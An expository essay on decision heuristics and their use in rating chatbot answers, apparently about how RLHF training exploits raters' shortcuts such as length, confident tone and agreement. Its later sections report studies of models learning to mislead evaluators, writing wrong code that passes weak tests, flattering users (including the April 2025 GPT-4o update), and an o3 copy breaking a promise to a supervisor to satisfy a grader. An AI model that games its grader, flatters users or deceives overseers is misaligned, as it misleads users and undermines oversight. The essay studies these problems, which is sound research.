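Here R is the number of pairs in which the cue points to the right city, and W is the number in which it points to the wrong one. Pairs in which both cities have a team, or neither does, don't count. The soccer cue has a validity of 0.87, and it discriminates between the cities (points to one of them) in 30% of pairs. The national capital cue has a validity of 1, because Berlin is the largest city, but it discriminates only in the 82 of 3,403 pairs that include Berlin.

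Take-the-best then works like this:

1. If only one of the cities is familiar, choose it. If neither is, guess.
2. If both are familiar, check the cue with the highest validity.
3. If one city is known to have the feature and the other isn't, choose the city with the feature and stop.
4. Otherwise, go to the cue with the next-highest validity. If the cues run out, guess.

Once the soccer cue points to one city, cues further down the list can't change the answer, even if the other city has a university, a state government and a better train connection. Ignoring those facts looks like a mistake, since they are also evidence about size.

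### Why one cue can be enough

Suppose the best way to combine four yes/no cues is to add them up with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. City A has the first two features, for a total of 12. City B has the first, third and fourth, for a total of 11. Someone using take-the-best, with the cues in this order, finds a tie on the first cue, sees that the second favors A, and chooses A without checking the rest. The full sum also favors A, because B's advantage on the last two cues is only 2 + 1, which is less than 4. Similarly, a city that wins on the first cue can't lose overall, because 4 + 2 + 1 is less than 8. With these weights, the first cue that differs between two cities always favors the one with the higher total.

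Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage stated the general condition. For yes/no cues in order of weight, each weight has to be larger than all the later ones put together:

wᵢ > wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂ + … + wₖ

Weights like these are called noncompensatory, because the later cues combined can't outweigh an earlier one. If the weights were 4, 3, 2 and 2 instead, City A would score 7 and City B 8, but take-the-best would still choose City A.

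Few real data sets meet this condition. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek fitted weighted sums to 51 data sets from fields such as medicine, ecology and sports. On average, 17% of the models fitted to a data set had noncompensatory weights, and in 32 data sets fewer than 1% did. Yet in the median data set, the first discriminating cue agreed with the full sum in 96% of comparisons when the cues were yes/no, and in 85% when numerical cues kept their original values.

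This is because Martignon and Hoffrage's condition guarantees agreement for every pair that could occur, but most pairs that do occur don't require it. Often one option is at least as good as the other on every cue, so the order and weights of the cues don't matter. In other cases one option stays ahead as the cues are added up from most to least important. Şimşek's example compares a pile of 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins with a pile of 3, 5 and 1. The second pile has more fifty-cent coins, but the first is ahead on dollars (6 to 3), on dollars and fifties together (10 to 8), and on all coins (12 to 9), so it must be worth more. In the median data set with yes/no cues, 89% of comparisons were of one of these two kinds.

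### When a biased rule predicts better

This explains how a one-cue rule can match a weighted sum, but not how it could ever beat one. For that, one needs to split up the error of a prediction. If someone learns a rule from a sample of past cases and uses it on a new case, then on average

squared error = (statistical bias)² + variance + irreducible noise

Statistical bias is how far off the rule's predictions are on average, over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Irreducible noise is the unpredictable part of the new case. A rule can have statistical bias without anyone having a cognitive bias, and the decomposition applies equally to regressions and people.

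Suppose a new bakery wants to predict how many loaves it will sell on a Monday. The true average is 40, with a variance of 25. One baker always predicts 38, which was the average at a previous shop. Another predicts the average of Monday sales so far.

| Prediction | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 38 | 4 | 0 | 25 | 29 |
| Average of 5 Mondays | 0 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
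| Average of 50 Mondays | 0 | 0.5 | 25 | 25.5 |

After five Mondays, the baker who ignores all the data is doing slightly better. After seven or more, the other baker does better. The early advantage of ignoring the data also depends on 38 being a good guess. If the new shop were on a busier street and sold 50 loaves on an average Monday, the squared bias would be 144.

Take-the-best is a less extreme version of "always 38". A regression has to estimate a weight for every cue from the sample, accounting for how the cues overlap. Take-the-best needs only the order of the cues and the direction in which each one points, and the direction can be learned from few examples, as Şimşek and Buckmann show in *Learning From Small Samples*. If a cue is right 80% of the time, someone who sees one informative example has an 80% chance of inferring its direction correctly, and so will decide the next case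 correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. After three examples this rises to 74%, and the maximum is 80%.

### Tests on real data

In the city-size task, Gigerenzer and Goldstein used all 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and nine cues. They simulated people who recognized from none to all of the cities and who knew different amounts about the ones they recognized. On average, take-the-best chose the larger city 65.8% of the time and multiple regression 65.7%. Tallying, which counts the cues in favor of each city and ignores their validity, got 65.6%. Take-the-best used about 6 of the 20 possible pieces of information per pair.

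Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated the regression weights from the populations of the same cities that were in the quiz, and they gave take-the-best the true order of the cues. This setup favored both methods and did not yet test prediction. The result shows that ignoring most of the information barely reduced accuracy in this environment, which is weaker than showing that it improved accuracy.

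The same simulation also produced a "less-is-more" effect, in which simulated people who recognized fewer cities did better. Someone who recognizes half the cities, and knows nothing else about them, will recognize exactly one city in about half of the pairs. Picking that city is right 80% of the time, and guessing on the other pairs brings the overall score to 65%. Someone who recognizes every city but knows nothing else has to guess every time and gets 50%. But the 80% came from a survey of 26 students in Chicago, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein held it constant however many cities a simulated person recognized. That assumption guaranteed that accuracy would drop at some point as recognition increased. More persuasive evidence comes from experiments they cite, in which American students did slightly better on German cities than on American ones, and German students did slightly better on American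 cities.

To test prediction properly, researchers train each method on one part of the data and score it on the rest. *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) reports such a test on 20 data sets, covering topics from house prices to the attractiveness of famous people.

| Method | Average number of cues used | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data |
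| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| One cue at a time, in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate on the data used to fit the models, but its accuracy fell nine points on new data, while that of take-the-best fell four. One would expect this if regression had more variance and take-the-best had only a little more bias.

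There are two reasons to be cautious about the three-point lead. First, the researchers had split numerical cues at the median into yes/no cues, so a house was either large or small, which discarded information a regression could have used. In Şimşek's 51 data sets, a weighted sum was right 79% of the time on average with the original numbers and 74% with yes/no cues. Second, the regression had no protection against overfitting (fitting chance patterns in the training sample), although statisticians have had ways to reduce it for decades.

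Later tests compared the heuristics with stronger methods. *Learning From Small Samples*, by Şimşek and Buckmann, used 63 data sets, each with between 13 and 601 objects to compare. When trained on half the objects, logistic regression averaged 74.7% accuracy, decision trees 74.6%, take-the-best 74.3% and tallying 72.5%. Always using the single most accurate cue gave 73.4%. With very few training examples, tallying generally did best. *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) added random forests (averages of many decision trees) and support vector machines on 56 data sets. On average the heuristics came within a few percentage points of the best method, and on many data sets they were the most accurate for at least some amounts of training data.

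Simple rules have usually performed close to the best available method and have sometimes beaten it, mostly when data were scarce. The problems studied are small by the standards of machine learning. A developer may train a reward model on tens of thousands of comparisons or more, and with that much data, variance is a much weaker reason to prefer a one-cue rule. The variance argument applies better to the rater, who has to judge an unfamiliar kind of answer after seeing only a few like it.

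### Keeping the information and trusting it less

If regression does worse because it gives a small sample too much weight, one could give the sample less weight without ignoring any of it. The baker who has seen five Mondays could predict halfway between 38 and the average so far. That prediction has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1.25, for a total error of 27.25 including the noise, which is lower than the error of either original baker.

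Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, showed that heuristics and regression are two ends of a scale of this kind. They started from ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimize

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

The first term measures how badly the weights fit the training data, and the second penalizes large weights. At θ = 0 this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, all the weights shrink toward zero. Parpart and colleagues proved that if the direction of each cue is known in advance, the weights also become more equal relative to each other. Only relative weights matter when comparing two options, so the limit is tallying. In Bayesian terms, tallying results from a prior belief in equal weights so strong that no data can change it. A second model, which penalizes only the use of information about how the cues overlap, has take-the-best as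 its limit.

Parpart and colleagues then tried the whole scale on the same 20 data sets on which heuristics had done well. In every one, the most accurate setting was between the two extremes. They also reran one of the original comparisons, on house prices, and found that take-the-best was more accurate than ordinary regression with 20 training pairs but less accurate with 100. They conclude that heuristics work because their built-in assumptions about the environment are roughly right, and that ignoring information has no benefit in itself.

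This seems right, and it rules out the strong version of "less is more". It is a weaker objection to ecological rationality, which already defined a good heuristic as one that fits its environment. Parpart and colleagues found the best strength for the prior by comparing accuracy on the test data at each strength. A person or program with only 20 examples would have to choose the strength without those results, and could choose badly. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) applies the idea by using tallying and take-the-best as starting assumptions that a regression can move away from as data accumulate.

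### Who picks the rule

All of this concerns how accurate a rule would be if people used it, but it's less clear how often they do. Experiments have found that burglars, police officers and customs officers often decide in a way that resembles take-the-best. But in *Fast and effective*, 26 people chose between job candidates described on three to five attributes of different importance, and they matched the correct weighted average about 86% of the time, taking only about 1.5 seconds per choice. Deciding quickly evidently doesn't by itself force people to rely on one cue. Parpart and colleagues also point out that a heuristic could describe people's choices well just because it mimics a more sophisticated process they are using.

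People may also keep using a rule when it no longer suits the situation. Todd and Gigerenzer report that more than 90% of participants in their experiments chose the city they recognized, even after learning facts about it that should have made them stop. They present this as evidence that people use the recognition rule, but it is also evidence that people can fail to notice when they shouldn't use it.

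Choosing the rule also takes work. Todd and Gigerenzer describe a procedure that uses at most three yes/no questions to decide whether a heart attack patient is at high risk. The questions are whether the patient's systolic blood pressure is above 91, whether the patient is over 62.5 years old, and whether the heart is beating unusually fast. The procedure classified patients more accurately than some much more complicated methods. A doctor can learn it in a minute, but only because statisticians first searched through many measurements from many patients to find those questions and cutoffs. Take-the-best needs less preparation, but it still needs an order for the cues. The best order is hard to compute, since even nine cues have about 186 million combinations of order and direction, but ordering cues by validity is nearly as accurate. On the German cities, Şimşek and Buckmann report accuracies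 of 75.8% for the best possible order, 74.2% for ordering by validity, and 70.0% for a random order.

Usually nobody has done this work for a rater who judges chatbot answers by length, and without feedback the rater's own experience gives no values for R or W. A developer could measure both by having specialists carefully assess, for instance, 500 pairs of answers to baking questions in which one answer is longer. If the longer answer is better in 300 pairs, length has a validity of 0.6, which makes it a poor cue to put first. If it is better in 450, the validity is 0.9, and length would be a reasonable cue for a tired rater to use. Either figure would hold only for answers like those in the sample, and training on the ratings changes the answers the chatbot gives.

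### Models that beat the judges they copy

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as success in training or a patient's recovery. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all of them. Many later comparisons had similar results. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* points out that much of the algorithms' past success in such contests came from simple methods, although people tend to discuss the contests as humans against complex machine learning.

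Meehl's formulas had an advantage because statisticians had fitted them to the actual outcomes. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg tested formulas fitted only to clinicians' judgments. He had 29 clinical psychologists' judgments of whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic, based on the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to predict that psychologist's judgments, without using the real diagnoses. In most cases, the formula was slightly more accurate than the psychologist it copied. On average, the psychologists' judgments correlated 0.28 with the real diagnoses, and the formulas' predictions correlated 0.31.

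The usual explanation is that a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time, and a person doesn't. Psychologists make this precise with the lens model equation, which splits up the correlation between a person's judgments and the outcomes:

accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's estimates. G is the correlation between those two sums, so it measures how good the judge's weights are. C is the correlation between the two sums' errors, and it is positive if the judge knows something useful that the weighted sum leaves out.

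Replacing a judge with a formula that copies them removes Rₛ from the first term and eliminates the second term, leaving G·Rₑ. Suppose G, Rₑ and Rₛ are all 0.8 and C is zero. The judge's accuracy is 0.51, and the formula's is 0.64. To match the formula, the judge would need a C of about 0.36, which is quite a lot of insight that the formula lacks. In 2008, Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth published a meta-analysis of studies that used this equation, covering 249 task environments from 86 articles over five decades. They found that people were fairly accurate on average, and that replacing them with linear models of their own judgments generally improved accuracy further.

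Both sides of the dispute can use this result. Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases tradition can cite it against expert judgment, since a few multiplications and additions do better than the expert. Kahneman later wrote a book about this kind of inconsistency in people's judgments. The result also lets researchers in the ecological tradition argue that a simple rule can be accurate, and that the experts had a sensible policy but applied it unreliably.

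Robyn Dawes tried weighted sums that used the right cues in the right directions but with random weights. On Goldberg's data, these had an average correlation of 0.30 with the diagnoses, almost the same as the copies of the psychologists. Equal weights got 0.34, and weights fitted to the real diagnoses got 0.46. On several other data sets, random weights beat the copies. So the copies were probably not preserving much of the experts' wisdom about how important each cue is. The experts contributed mostly by knowing which cues to look at and which way they point, the same information that makes tallying work.

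### From one judge to a reward model

A reward model is also a model of judges, but the developer fits it to many raters at once. Although the model learns only from raters, it can be more accurate than a typical rater because their random errors largely cancel out. Goldberg's formulas had the same advantage over the psychologists.

How far this goes depends on how much the raters' errors have in common. If each rater's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ, the average of n raters has an error variance of

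σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the raters' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging ten raters cuts the variance to a tenth. With ρ = 0.2, averaging ten raters cuts it only to 0.28 of the original, and no number of raters can bring it below 0.2. A thousand such raters are about as good as five independent ones. If all the raters judge answers by length, ρ may be high. It would help if some judged by length, others by whether the answer names a specific cause, and others by whether it gives a fix, even if each rater used only one cue. Averaging their choices would then be a form of tallying.

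Goldberg chose which scores went into his formulas. If a psychologist had been swayed by a patient's handwriting, the formula could have picked that up only insofar as handwriting was related to the questionnaire scores. A reward model also reduces noise, but it takes the whole text of an answer as its input, so it can learn a shared preference for length or a confident tone as easily as a preference for correct answers.

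Removing inconsistency from human judgments can also remove knowledge that people have. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the movies this week. Even if the formula is usually accurate, a person who has heard that the moviegoer just broke a leg should ignore it. Similarly, a rater might reject an otherwise excellent answer about bread because it suggests adding milk powder and the person asking had mentioned a milk allergy. If the training data contain only a few cases like this, the reward model may fit the usual pattern and treat the rejection as a rating error. The same problem arises when an overseer stops a system for a reason that no formula includes. Whether to trust the overseer then depends partly on whether they have had the chance to learn from feedback on similar cases.

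## How raters' shortcuts fare when a model is trained on them

Suppose the specialists find that length has a validity of 0.7 for baking answers, so a rater who picks the longer answer does fairly well. The developer then trains the chatbot on the ratings, and it starts to write longer answers. Whether length remains a good guide depends on what the extra words contain.

### Length

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, asked 51 practicing lawyers to evaluate documents that a language model had written for 30 legal tasks. The researchers had instructed the model to write each document at one of three levels of quality. When lawyers compared two documents, they picked the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Higher-quality documents also tended to be longer, so length was a helpful cue. For 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the worse document to reverse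 which of the two was longer, and asked lawyers from the first round to judge the new pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' original advantage over chance was associated with length.

This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. If so, quality contributed about 34% of the original advantage and length 66%. When the better document was shorter, length would have outweighed quality, and the lawyers would have picked the better document slightly less than half the time.

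Yang and colleagues are reluctant to call this a length bias, because a legal document that covers more edge cases may be both better and longer. Another result also supports the lawyers' shortcut. When the lawyers scored some documents against detailed checklists written by legal experts, they took a median of 4.7 minutes per document, and the better document scored higher only 54.2% of the time. Comparing two documents took 1.9 minutes, and the researchers suggest that the lawyers may have been this quick partly because they relied on length. If so, the shortcut did better than the slower checklists, but only while longer documents tended to be better.

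Doctors also tend to prefer longer answers. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analyzed 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by more than 700 clinicians. For 5,168 of these, they used the clinicians' more detailed ratings to predict each choice. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (a pseudo-R² of 0.588 against 0.551, where 0 means no predictive value). Elhassan and colleagues call the first group "surface" features, but completeness seems more than superficial, since a medical answer that omits a warning sign can be dangerous. They don't separate the effect of length from the effects of clarity and completeness, and they mention formatting as a possible influence but don't measure it.

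Their data also provide some evidence on whether length is a good cue for judging medical answers. Clinicians found serious accuracy problems in about 50% of ratings of long answers and 24% of ratings of short ones. Part of that gap may come from harder cases getting longer answers, so it is a reason to check whether the longer of two answers to the same question is usually worse, but doesn't establish that it is.

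Other results suggest that the preference for longer answers is weaker or more variable. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that length alone could not reliably distinguish them. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI models that judge other models' answers, found that people's preference for longer answers varied by language and was strongest in Hindi, where people picked the longer answer as more relevant 85.6% of the time.

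Replacing human raters with AI judges does not necessarily remove the preference for longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favored them 11.3 percentage points more than people did, though two smaller models favored them slightly less. When people called a pair a tie and an AI judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

### Confident tone

A confident tone can be a useful cue in conversation, because people who know a subject often sound surer than people who don't. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested what happens when tone no longer depends on knowledge. The researchers told several language models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority, as if very knowledgeable. Paid raters then marked factual errors, with instructions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers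 also checked a sample more carefully themselves, for comparison.

| Tone of answer | Answers in which raters marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, raters reported fewer errors while the researchers found more. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious answers contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' sample was small, at about 300 examples per error type, and they knew what they hoped to find. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for these problems to explain easily.

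A separate group of raters gave the same answers an overall score, which correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded. A reward model trained on such scores would have learned to reward assertiveness. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers scored equally well, but this is weak evidence about RLHF because the models differed in other ways too. These models date from 2023. Current ones make fewer factual errors, but that doesn't by itself make raters better at noticing the errors that remain.

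### Agreement with the rater

Concern about sycophancy also dates from that period. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and others, which found that optimizing models for human preferences can make them more sycophantic and less truthful. More recent experiments have measured how much people like an AI that agrees with them.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both when they read about a hypothetical situation and when they talked to the AI. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more. In a study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic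 AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

That last result makes it harder to call the choice a mistake, since someone who wants to feel understood may have chosen well. The problem arises when a developer treats the choice as a measure of advice quality, because the person was answering a different question.

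People don't always rate the most flattering answer highest. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave the most sycophantic AI persona an average of 4.47 out of 5 for respect, compared with 3.66 for the "objective" persona. But an AI with no special persona scored highest on satisfaction (4.41, against 3.76 for the objective one) and trust (4.26 against 3.73). In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose from critical responses to neutral or mildly supportive ones, then mostly fell as the flattery grew stronger. One participant in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) compared an overly agreeable AI to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously.

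So raters do penalize flattery, at least when they notice it. Training on their ratings should push a model toward the amount of agreement they like best, which is more than an objective answer would offer but not enough to make them suspicious. This limits how extreme the flattery gets, but the same raters will have difficulty spotting what remains.

### How a good cue goes bad

Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general problem as spurious correlation, in which training rewards a behavior because it usually accompanies the real goal, even though it has no value in itself.

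Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of answers from a chatbot before training. In 40 pairs, one answer is longer because it contains more useful information, and it is always the better one. In the other 60, the difference in length has nothing to do with quality, so the longer answer is better in 30. A rater who always picks the longer answer is therefore right in 70 pairs. The reward model learns from these choices to give longer answers higher scores, and the chatbot learns to write longer answers.

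The easiest way to lengthen an answer is to restate the question, add caveats and repeat the conclusion. The chatbot can do this to good and bad answers. Once differences in length mostly reflect padding, the longer answer is better in only 50 of 100 pairs. The rater applies the same rule as before, but accuracy falls from 70% to chance. If the chatbot added the most padding to its weakest answers, the longer answer might be better in only 40 pairs, and the rater would do worse than chance.

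Even a cue that has little influence on ordinary choices can have this effect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reward model adds 0.1 to an answer's score for every 100 words. If two otherwise equal answers differ by 50 words, the formula for raters' choices, with β = 1, gives the longer one a 51% chance of winning, so length would appear hardly to matter in the data. But a chatbot that adds 1,000 words gains a full point, which raises the chance to 73%. The weak effect in *Preference learning in shades of gray* is therefore only partly reassuring, because training can produce much larger differences in length than the original data contained. There is presumably a limit, since Hosking and colleagues found that raters liked longer answers only until repetition became a problem.

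Agreement stops being evidence that a rater is right when the other source just repeats the rater's belief. Suppose a rater is right about 70% of yes/no questions and an independent source is right about 80%. If the two agree, the chance that both are right is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 90%, so the rater has good reason to be reassured. If the source is instead a chatbot that guesses what the rater believes and repeats it, the shared answer is right only 70% of the time, though the rater may feel just as reassured.

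Both psychological programs can explain these cases. Gigerenzer could say that the raters' rule was reasonable for the answers they learned it from, and that the developer then changed the environment. Kahneman and Tversky could say that the raters now make a systematic error without noticing, as one would expect of people who judge an answer's quality by how much it resembles a good answer.

The two descriptions are compatible, but this case creates a difficulty for ecological rationality that the German cities did not. People don't found soccer teams to influence quiz answers, so the soccer cue stays as good as it was, however many people use it. In RLHF, when raters rely on a cue, training rewards the chatbot for faking it. A rule can therefore fit the current answers very well and still produce poor training data. Developers would need to ask how hard the cue is to fake. Padding an answer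 is easy, but it is hard to write a program that passes a thorough set of tests without solving the problem.

### Raters' errors before and after RLHF

The padded-answers example assumed that raters would keep using the old rule. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how real evaluators fare. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a computer program, and the researchers knew which outputs were correct.

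| Task and source of training reward | Wrong judgments, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading questions, ratings from the same task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively. In the first case, the evaluators ended up with an error rate above the 50% they would have had by guessing between the two possible answers.

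In the programming task, training made passing an evaluator's tests weaker evidence that a program was correct. Evaluators in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, about 2.4 per program. This shortcut was sensible because the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's tests, usually three to five. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% but was easier to catch. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators relied even more on their tests.

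Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the change. Training in general does not seem to be the cause either, since models that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong.

The experiment used small models, and the programming reward was a stand-in for human ratings. The reward's correlation with evaluators' judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. The time limits are probably a more serious limitation. Evaluators might have caught many of the errors with an hour per program, though raters in practice often have less than ten minutes. The results are still better evidence than a drop in a reward model's accuracy would be, because the evaluators themselves got worse at telling correct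 answers from incorrect ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

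The GPT-4o update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it also found that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

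Before the release, OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was "slightly off". None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against good quantitative results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI treated users' approval as evidence of whether the model was good for them, and decided that the evidence was misleading. Had approval been the goal, the update would have been a success. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings in training and again in the trial before release, where it also looked at other measures of what users liked. A check based on the same kind of approval as the training reward is unlikely to catch a model that has learned to win approval.

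This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. So nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks. Still, the episode shows that the problem can get through a large developer's review process, and that a few people who knew the model well noticed something that did not show up in the totals.

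### Models that follow the grader

A model could learn to work out whatever the grader rewards and then do it, which is a more general strategy than writing longer answers or agreeing with the user. The grader is the person or system that scores the model's outputs during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, this model behaves just like one whose goal is to follow the developer's wishes.

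Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained some copies on made-up documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained other copies on documents with the two preferences reversed. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only with a certain tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

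A copy of the model from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late copy already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so their main effect was to make it keep the promise when they taught it that the grader rewards honesty.

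The researchers also used harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, where the grader's preference conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership. Across 14 sets of tasks, the model followed the grader's preference more as training went on, though the increase was clear on some tasks and small or uncertain on others. When the conflict was between users and leadership, with no grader involved, the model's behavior changed comparatively little.

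The grader in these documents was an automated program, and training on human ratings may not have the same effect. If it does, replacing one cue with another will help less than one might hope. Suppose a developer discovers the padding and tells raters to reward short answers that name a specific cause. A chatbot that has only learned to pad would need to learn a new habit, but one that has learned to produce whatever the grader rewards could start naming specific causes as soon as it detects the new instructions, whether or not it can identify why the bread did not rise.

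### Easy comparisons

The evidence so far arguably concentrates on hard cases. In many pairs one answer is plainly worse, and raters usually choose the better one. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the model had written for a different question, and raters scored them lower than the real answer over 97% of the time. In the medical data, clinicians chose an answer they had rated less accurate in only 2.1% of comparisons, and one they had rated more harmful in 4.0%.

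The objection is right about much of what RLHF does. Raters who can recognize irrelevant or garbled answers can train a model to stop writing them. The clinicians' figures are less reassuring, however, because the same person chose the answer and gave the ratings. If a confident tone hid an error from a clinician, it would have raised the answer's accuracy rating as well as its chance of being chosen, so the rating and the choice would agree despite the error. In 39% of comparisons, the clinicians rated the chosen answer no more accurate than the other one, so something other than rated accuracy must have decided many of those choices.

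When raters judge easy pairs correctly, training on their judgments also tends to make those pairs rarer. In another invented example, raters are right on 97% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones, which is roughly how Wen and colleagues' evaluators did on reading questions after the first kind of training. If 80 of 100 pairs are easy, the raters are right on about 86 overall. Once training has removed most of the obvious failures, only 20 pairs in 100 are easy, and the same raters are right on about 51, even though their accuracy on each kind of pair hasn't changed.

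A developer who measured the raters' accuracy at the start would have no reason to expect this. For the baking answers, the specialists would have to assess a new set of pairs after each round of training, with enough pairs in which both answers look good.

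## Inferring what people want from imperfect judgments

A developer who suspects that raters judge responses by length can still use the ratings to try to infer what the raters wanted. This requires a planner, an assumed process that turns what a person wants into what the person does. The standard choice model is a simple planner with only random errors, and a developer can add a systematic bias to it.

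Most research on this method uses people's actions rather than their ratings. It is called inverse reinforcement learning, and in it a program observes someone's behavior and infers the reward they are pursuing. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Travelers usually know what they want from a route and can try another one the next day, so a model that treats them as planners who make only random errors is probably fairly accurate.

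Economists have long used similar mathematics to predict choices in situations with no precedent. For example, Denmark had rarely changed its high tax on new cars, so a model that only copied past behavior could not have predicted how buyers would react to a lower one. Economists instead inferred buyers' preferences from their existing choices and used those preferences to calculate the reaction.

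### Donuts on the way to the café

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe Alice, who sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route. The route passes a donut shop, where she stops to eat. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to another branch closer to where she started.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain both parts of Alice's walk. A reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. Suppose the café is worth 10 to her and a donut 6, with k = 1. The donut shop is 4 steps from her starting point and the café is 6. At the start, the donut counts for 6/5 = 1.2 and the café for 10/7 = 1.4, so she heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut counts for its full 6 and the café, now 2 steps away, for 10/3 = 3.3, so she goes in for a donut.

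Under exponential discounting, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same percentage, so getting closer to two rewards never changes which is worth more. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that every other form of discounting can produce reversals like Alice's.

If the donut is worth 6 to Alice, her walk is consistent with the café being worth anything between 8.4 and 18. If the café were worth less, she would not have headed for it, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the donuts. So on this account she prefers the café, even though she ate a donut.

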